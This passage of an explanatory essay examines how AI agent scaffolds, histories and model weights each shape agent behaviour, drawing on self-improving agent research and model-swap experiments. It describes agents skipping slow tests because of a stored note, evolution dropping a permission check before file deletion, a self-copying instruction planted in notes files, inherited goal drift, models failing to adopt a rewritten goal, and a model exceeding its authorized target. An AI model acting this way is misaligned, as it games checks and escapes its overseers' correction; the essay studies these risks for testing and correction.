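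Always choosing the best agent resembles the method of SICA, an earlier self-improving agent that promotes its best version to write the next one (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). In the Darwin Gödel Machine, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents. A rule that always picked the highest score would probably have abandoned that line.

The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. The researchers report repeated runs of the full system only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The Polyglot figures in the table also come from a few dozen tasks that the system had used to choose among agents. On the entire benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, still more than double the starting agent's 14.2%, but selection had clearly favoured some agents that were lucky on those few dozen tasks.

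### Comparing relatives

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each change responds to the records of a single agent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use the rest of the archive in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. They build on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which picks parents by how well all their descendants perform, so a mediocre agent with excellent grandchildren counts as a good parent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces this way of choosing parents to the biologist Julian Huxley's concept of a clade, an ancestor together with everything descended from it.

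The Mendel version has three ways of making a child. The agent can study one of its own failures, as before. It can compare its own behaviour on two tasks, at least one of which it failed. Or it can compare its failure with another lineage's attempt at the same task. Liu and colleagues call this last method hybridization. The agent reads how its relative approached the task and writes its own version of whatever seemed to help. This is closer to imitation than to sexual reproduction, because the system doesn't splice code from two parents.

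They explain the benefit with a simple model. A scaffold has L features, d of which are faulty, and each task needs k features to work at once. The chance of solving a task is then approximately:

P = ((L − d)/L)^k

If five of 20 features are faulty and each task needs four, the chance that a task succeeds is 0.75^4, or about 32%. Repairing one faulty feature raises it to 0.8^4, or about 41%, but it is hard to know which feature to repair. If one of the four features needed for a failed task is faulty, a random guess among them finds it a quarter of the time. If a second task fails because of the same feature, and the two tasks share only two features, a guess between those two is right half the time.

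The proof that comparison helps holds only if the evidence is sound. If the two tasks failed for different reasons, the fault may lie in neither of the features they share, and the comparison will lead the agent to look in the wrong place. In the team's simulations, the extra methods gave no advantage when comparisons didn't make a successful repair more likely.

Experiments with real agents used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, and gave each method 200 task evaluations. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting scaffold solved 68.3%, the Huxley method 73.3% and the Mendel method 78.3%, so Mendel solved three more tasks than Huxley. The differences were much larger on Polyglot, where the starting scaffold solved 50.8%, Huxley 77.9% and Mendel 93.2%.

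Both kinds of comparison seemed to matter, since success on Polyglot fell to 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and to 74.6% without comparisons between lineages. But the Huxley method, which makes neither comparison, scored higher than 74.6%. Runs of the same method probably vary by several points, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run few repetitions. The large gain over the starting scaffold is much more certain than the ranking of the methods.

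Selection also fits a scaffold to the tasks it encounters. After evolving on Polyglot, the Huxley scaffold scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems from large projects, slightly below the starting scaffold's 16.7%. The Mendel scaffold, which also evolved on Polyglot, scored 26.7%, so at least some of its changes were useful beyond Polyglot.

### Scaffolds as genes, models as copying machinery

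Liu and colleagues call a scaffold's source code its genotype and its results on tasks its phenotype. Dawkins's three conditions support calling the code a genotype. The archive contains variants of the code. Replacing one variant with another changes how well the agent performs, while the weights stay the same. A variant's performance affects how many children it has, and each child inherits most of the parent's code unchanged.

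When training changes the weights and leaves the scaffold alone, a tendency in the weights acts as an allele. Here the scaffold changes and the weights stay fixed. Because the weights have only one variant, nothing in them can spread at the expense of an alternative, and the scaffold can't be their extended phenotype, even though the model wrote much of it. If the scaffold code is the replicator, the model's behavior inside it is one of the code's effects, just as an infected shrimp's swimming is an effect of the worm. For example, a better editing tool spreads because of what it leads the model to do.

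*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes the model in such systems as "the mutation operator, not the entity that reproduces". In Hintze's own experiments, the language model itself reproduces. A 1,791-byte program trains a small network until the network can recite the program. The network then writes the program out, occasionally with errors, and that text trains the next network. In each of three generations, between 14 and 15 of 20 offspring texts were exact copies, and every text with an error failed to produce a working network. When Hintze added comments to the program, which the computer ignores, a network with an error in a comment survived and passed the error on to all 20 of its offspring.

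Copying a large model's weight file also reproduces the model, but the copy is exact, so selection has no new variants to act on. The scaffolds in Zhang's archive can supply new variants because each child is meant to differ from its parent.

The comparison with genes has limits. Genetic mutations occur without regard to what the organism needs, whereas the model reads about its failures and tries to fix them. The outer program also reduces an agent's chance of being a parent again once it has several working children, a rule with no equivalent among ordinary animals. Agents in the archive never die, so selection works only through how many children they have.

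In Godfrey-Smith's terms, evolved scaffold code is mostly a scaffolded reproducer, because it depends on a model to write the changes and on an outer program to choose parents and store the copies. Hintze compares such cases to a bus timetable that a computer improves by selection. The timetable can't replicate itself and isn't alive. Self-replication matters to Hintze, who is asking whether language models could be alive, but a scaffolded reproducer can have a line of descent without it.

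Scaffold code does more towards its own reproduction than a timetable does, because the parent's editing tool makes the child. A scaffold with a broken editing tool therefore cannot reproduce. Only 51.3% of the children in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code, compared with 32.5% both when the starting agent made every change and when there was no archive. Scaffolds might therefore evolve to produce working children more often, as well as to program better. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, goes further by letting agents rewrite the procedure they use to propose and apply changes. The agent then contains more of the machinery that copies it, somewhat as a mitochondrion retains part of what its free-living ancestors had.

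A scaffold can change without having descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while it works on a problem. A single agent that does this is developing, like a beaver whose muscles grow with use. It becomes part of an evolving population only if several altered versions exist and some are copied more than others.

Selection keeps whatever raises the score, even if it makes the agent less safe. Suppose the payroll agent's scaffold asks permission before it deletes files, and this slows it down on a benchmark. A child without the check would score higher and leave more descendants, though the model itself would be as cautious as before. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark doesn't measure safety, the process could amplify such faults over generations. They ran their agents in isolated environments, and the archive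 lets them trace each change to the parent that made it.

### Hammers, hosts and scaffolded agents

*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, a forum post, extends Godfrey-Smith's third category from reproduction to agency. It defines a scaffolded agent as something that achieves its goals only by relying on "agentic machinery" that isn't its own. A person who needs a hammer to put up a shelf might count under that definition, so the post tries to distinguish using a tool from depending on a host.

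A person can look for a hammer, work out how to hold it and use a stone if there isn't one, because hands and a brain let people use many things for many goals. A virus can only drift until it meets a cell of the right kind. The post concludes that an ordinary agent includes some flexible way to connect itself to whatever it needs, whereas a scaffolded agent depends on meeting a specific thing it can fit into. A scaffolded agent can also be seen as a goal that needs an agent to pursue it.

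This distinction is useful for describing a language model's surroundings. The shell is like the hammer, because the model can often find another way to do the job if a command is missing. The scaffold is more like a host, because the model can't act without one. But a capable model can work in many scaffolds, while a virus may need one type of cell. The scaffold also depends on the model, since it does nothing without one.

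A serious weakness of the definition is that it doesn't explain what makes something a goal. A door handle "waits" for a hand and helps a door to open, but calling it an agent isn't useful. The post partly concedes this by suggesting the more cautious name "scaffolded optimizer". Its final example, a goal in a human mind that takes its turn directing planning, is also a poor match for a virus. The goal and the planning belong to the same person, so the relation is more like that between a cell's own DNA and the machinery that reads it.

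A line in a notes file can also reproduce without being an agent. Suppose someone adds "copy this line into every notes file you create" to the payroll agent's notes, and the model follows the instruction. The line is as clear a scaffolded reproducer as a virus, because other systems supply all the machinery that copies it. But it doesn't pursue anything or adjust to obstacles. If a scaffold blocks the copying, the line stops spreading unless the model finds another way to copy it.

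The line "keep the tests under five minutes, whatever it takes" is the opposite case. It may never be copied, but any capable model that loads and accepts it will look for ways to achieve it, including skipping the slow tests, and replacing the model wouldn't remove it. It is the best candidate for what the post calls a scaffolded agent, although it is simpler to call it a stored goal.

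## What exchanging models and scaffolds shows

If a line in the notes file makes an agent skip the slow tests, the agent should keep skipping them after the company installs a different model. If the habit comes from the old model's weights, the agent should stop skipping them after the change, and the old model should still skip them wherever else it runs. One can therefore look for the source of a behaviour by replacing one part of an agent, keeping another, and seeing which part the behaviour stays with. Moving eggs between nests to see which kind of nest the chicks later build is the same kind of experiment.

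The method works well when one part controls the behaviour on its own. When the parts affect each other's contributions, the result depends on which other parts were in place.

### Two models and two scaffolds

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks in two scaffolds, and the table shows how many they solve.

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 90 |

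Model 2 is better by 10 points in scaffold A and by 30 in scaffold B. Perhaps B lets the agent run tests, and model 2 makes better use of the results.

An engineer who replaces model 1 in scaffold A with model 2 in scaffold B gains 50 points. If she changes the model first, the new model adds 10 points and the new scaffold adds 40. If she changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 20 and the model adds 30. The model's share of the improvement is therefore 20% or 60%, depending on the order, and neither order is more correct.

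Researchers often use an analysis of variance for such tables. It divides the variation in scores into the average difference between models, the average difference between scaffolds, and an interaction, which depends on the particular combination. Here the overall average is 60. The models' averages are 10 points above and below it, and the scaffolds' averages are 15 points above and below. Adding these effects predicts 35 for model 1 in scaffold A, but the actual score is 40, and the predictions for the other three cells are also off by 5 points. The squares of 10, 15 and 5 are 100, 225 and 25, which add up to 350, so the model accounts for 29% of the variation, the scaffold for 64% and the interaction for 7%.

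These percentages don't measure how much of the result each factor caused. Lewontin (1974) explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If two men each lay bricks, we can compare their contributions to the wall by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't show how much of the wall each man built. Lewontin was writing about genes and environments. He pointed out that even if a trait has a heritability of 1, a simple change in the environment may alter it completely. High heritability therefore doesn't mean, as some people had thought, that changing the environment would do little good.

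His main argument is that an analysis of variance describes only the mixture of cases sampled. Suppose people use scaffold B for nine runs out of ten, and each model for half of the runs in each scaffold. The model's share of the variation rises from 29% to 69%, and the scaffold's falls to 28%, although the four scores have not changed. Removing a source of variation can even increase the total. The four scores in the table have a variance of 350. If everyone switched to model 2, differences between models would disappear, but the remaining scores of 50 and 90 would have a variance of 400.

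Lewontin recommended instead studying the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The table of four scores is a small example. He made an exception for effects that add up. If model 2 had scored 70 in scaffold B, the better model would add 10 points and the better scaffold 20, whichever was changed first.

Even a complete table doesn't show which feature of a scaffold makes the difference. To find that out, one has to know what the scaffolds do differently. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for not clearly distinguishing an effect from the measurable factors behind it.

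### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation that runs it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Those two runs used different settings for how much the model reasons, so the rows of the following table make a fairer comparison.

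| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what they keep between requests to the model. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

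OpenAI had described the same problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

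Reasoning effort and harness have a large interaction in Astra's results. Changing the reasoning effort moves Astra's score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since scores near 100% have little room to rise. But extra reasoning probably also helps more when the model has to repeat so much of its reasoning.

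News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison changes both the model and the harness, because Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, still far above Sol's. Completing the comparison would require Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same games, but OpenAI's own comparison used the public games.

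OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes this reasoning removes something the model produced and learned to rely on. The Standard score therefore doesn't isolate the model's own ability, and the gain above it isn't simply help from the scaffold. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

### Larger comparisons

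Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, repeating each task three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. When they compared scaffolds, they changed only the scaffold. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between model and scaffold for 12%, and chance differences between repeated runs for 18%. No scaffold was best for every model and task.

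The results also illustrate Lewontin's point about samples, because the relative effects of model and scaffold depended on which models were compared. On questions about long patient histories, changing the model produced more variation than changing the scaffold when Wang and colleagues included all five models, but less among the three models in their main comparison.

Much of the difference in scores between scaffolds came from whether the agent delivered an answer. On tasks answered under every scaffold, scores usually differed by 2 to 6 percentage points, while the share of tasks answered differed by up to 54 percentage points.

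To study individual features, the team built a scaffold with parts they could switch off. One part displayed the model's current plan on every turn. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B gave up much sooner on web browser tasks, and its success rate fell from 18% to almost nothing. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at about 44% with or without the display. An engineer who tested only Qwen would conclude that the display was useless for these tasks.

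*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a much smaller effect from the scaffold. It tested every combination of three models and three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The model's share looks small next to the medical result largely because Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks first, which removes most of the variation from differences in task difficulty. The ratio of the model's share to the scaffold's is easier to compare, at about nine to one for coding and five to one for medicine.

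Working habits in the coding study depended mostly on the model. Inkling spent 42–51% of its time in every scaffold reading and searching, whereas GLM-5.3 spent 30–58% of its time testing, building and checking code. The scaffold had more influence on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

### A new model with an old history

In all these comparisons, the agent started with no history. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the model partway through a series of connected tasks, such as purchases that had to fit earlier ones. The new model received the complete record of the old model's sessions, including the old model's reasoning.

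When each model worked from its own history, the small Qwen3.5-4B typed shopping queries averaging 3.8 words, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B typed queries averaging 8.2. When the larger model took over the smaller one's history, its queries shrank to about 4.5 words. When the smaller model took over the larger one's, its queries grew to about 7.9. Query length therefore depended almost entirely on the history rather than the model.

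Performance moved in the same direction, with the smaller model gaining roughly 35 points on shopping tasks when it was given the larger model's history. Some of that gain could come from inheriting better purchases, so Choi and colleagues also compared runs in which the earlier sessions had the same successes and failures. The effect was smaller in those runs but still present.

Other habits depended mainly on the weights, at least in some tasks. When searching the web, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote about seven times as much reasoning per step as Qwen3.5-4B, and exchanging histories moved either model only 10–21% of the way towards the other. In the shopping tasks, however, exchanging histories moved the length of their first piece of reasoning all or nearly all of the way, so the same kind of habit can depend on the model in one task and on the history in another.

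In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) swapped models while keeping the memory store the same. Two small models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, each wrote notes on 48 invented histories, then answered questions from their own notes and from the other model's.

| Reader | From Llama's notes | From Qwen's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
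| Qwen | 33.9% | 47.2% |

Accuracy depended mainly on which model had written the notes, and hardly at all on which model read them. Llama's notes left out more of the facts, and no model reading them could recover what was missing. When the models instead recorded facts in a fixed format, with set names for each relation, accuracy depended on which model was reading. Llama answered about 84.5% of questions correctly and Qwen 98.8%, whichever of them had filled in the store. Goyal and Ray designed the format for these histories, so it might not work as well with the untidy contents of a real notes file.

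Goal drift can also carry over when one model continues another's run. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated hedge fund to maximize profit, while messages pressed them to favour low emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini gradually drifted from its goal, but all the newer models kept to it for 30 steps. The newer models then continued from a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

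In another version, the goal changed from low emissions to profit partway through. Several models recognized the change and put new money into profitable shares, but failed to sell the environmental shares that GPT-4o-mini had left in the portfolio. So part of what they inherited was in the environment, like a dam that a beaver takes over from unrelated beavers.

There is little evidence on persistence. Menon et al. and Choi et al. put the old history directly into the new model's context, where it is harder to ignore than a file. Goyal and Ray used a store but tested only whether facts survived. None of these experiments replaced the model in a working agent and then followed a false note or a stored goal through later sessions, which is the test most relevant to the payroll agent.

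### Consequences for testing and correction

A test of the model alone would have missed the inherited drift. Qwen3-235B kept to its goal when it began with a clean history but drifted when it took over from GPT-4o-mini, even though its weights were the same. Developers who expect an agent to inherit records should therefore also test it with bad ones.

Scaffolds can change safety results even when the average effect is small. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation. But one scaffold, which splits a question among several calls and combines the answers, worsened Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and improved Llama 4's by 18.8 on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The average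 of the two scores moved by only one point.

The change may come from the question's format rather than from the scaffold making Opus more eager to please. Gringras found that splitting the question usually removed the multiple-choice options before it reached the separate calls, and format alone can alter these scores considerably. Still, a score for the bare model wouldn't have predicted either result.

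Retraining is also limited, because it leaves the advice to skip the slow tests in the notes file. A better model may check that advice before following it, much as GPT-5.1 recovered from the drift it inherited. But if the company relies on the model to do this, it should test whether the model does.

One could also clean the records when the model changes. Choi and colleagues summarized a weaker model's history before passing it to a stronger one, which reduced the transfer of habits. For the two Qwen models, this raised the average score from 23.7 to 29.9. But when the smaller model replaced the larger one, summaries cut the score from 28.6 to 14.7, presumably because they also removed useful examples. Summaries can also permanently lose facts. When Goyal and Ray had a model rewrite inherited notes without the original history, accuracy never reached 90% of the new model's accuracy with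 its own notes. With the original history available, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, but Llama never did. It therefore seems sensible to keep the original records for repairs, even if the new model doesn't work from them directly.

Correcting the scaffold can be quicker. Engineers could make the payroll agent's scaffold run the slow tests before every change, regardless of the model's output or the contents of its notes. This would help only in deployments that use the same scaffold, and the same model could still skip tests in another company's scaffold. A fix that works for one model also doesn't always work for the next, as the plan display in the medical study shows.

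Changing an agent's instructions may not be enough either if its history stays. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

### Why the model may still matter most

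There are still good reasons to treat the model as the main unit. One set of weights may run in thousands of scaffolds, so a fault in the weights, or a correction to them, can affect all of those scaffolds. In both large crossed comparisons, the model also accounted for several times as much of the variation as the scaffold did.

Some dangerous behaviour seems to change with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own models, and the comparison isolates the model's effect only if both ran under the same conditions. If they did, the new weights removed a fault that engineers would otherwise have had to guard against in every scaffold.

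Scaffolds may also matter less as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects coding scores that range from 23.2% to 38.8% across scaffolds for GPT-4o, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. These scores are only weak evidence of a trend, because they come from different developers' reports and the second range mixes two models. The score of Astra, a much newer model, still differed by 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 between harnesses at the same reasoning effort.

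A capable model can also replace missing parts of a scaffold. ARC Prize gave Astra a third harness in which it could run its own code. For each game, Astra wrote its own tools, including programs to read the board, search for moves and plan ahead. In a maze game, it began with a pathfinding program, then added others for combat and for predicting where the guards would go. Leaving a tool out of the scaffold is therefore weak protection if the model can write and run such programs itself.

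But Astra could build those tools only because the harness let it run code and keep the results. In the Standard harness it could keep notes, and it invented a compact notation for recording the state of a game and its next moves. It still scored far lower than with the Provider Adapter, so its notes evidently didn't make up for the reasoning that the Standard harness discarded.
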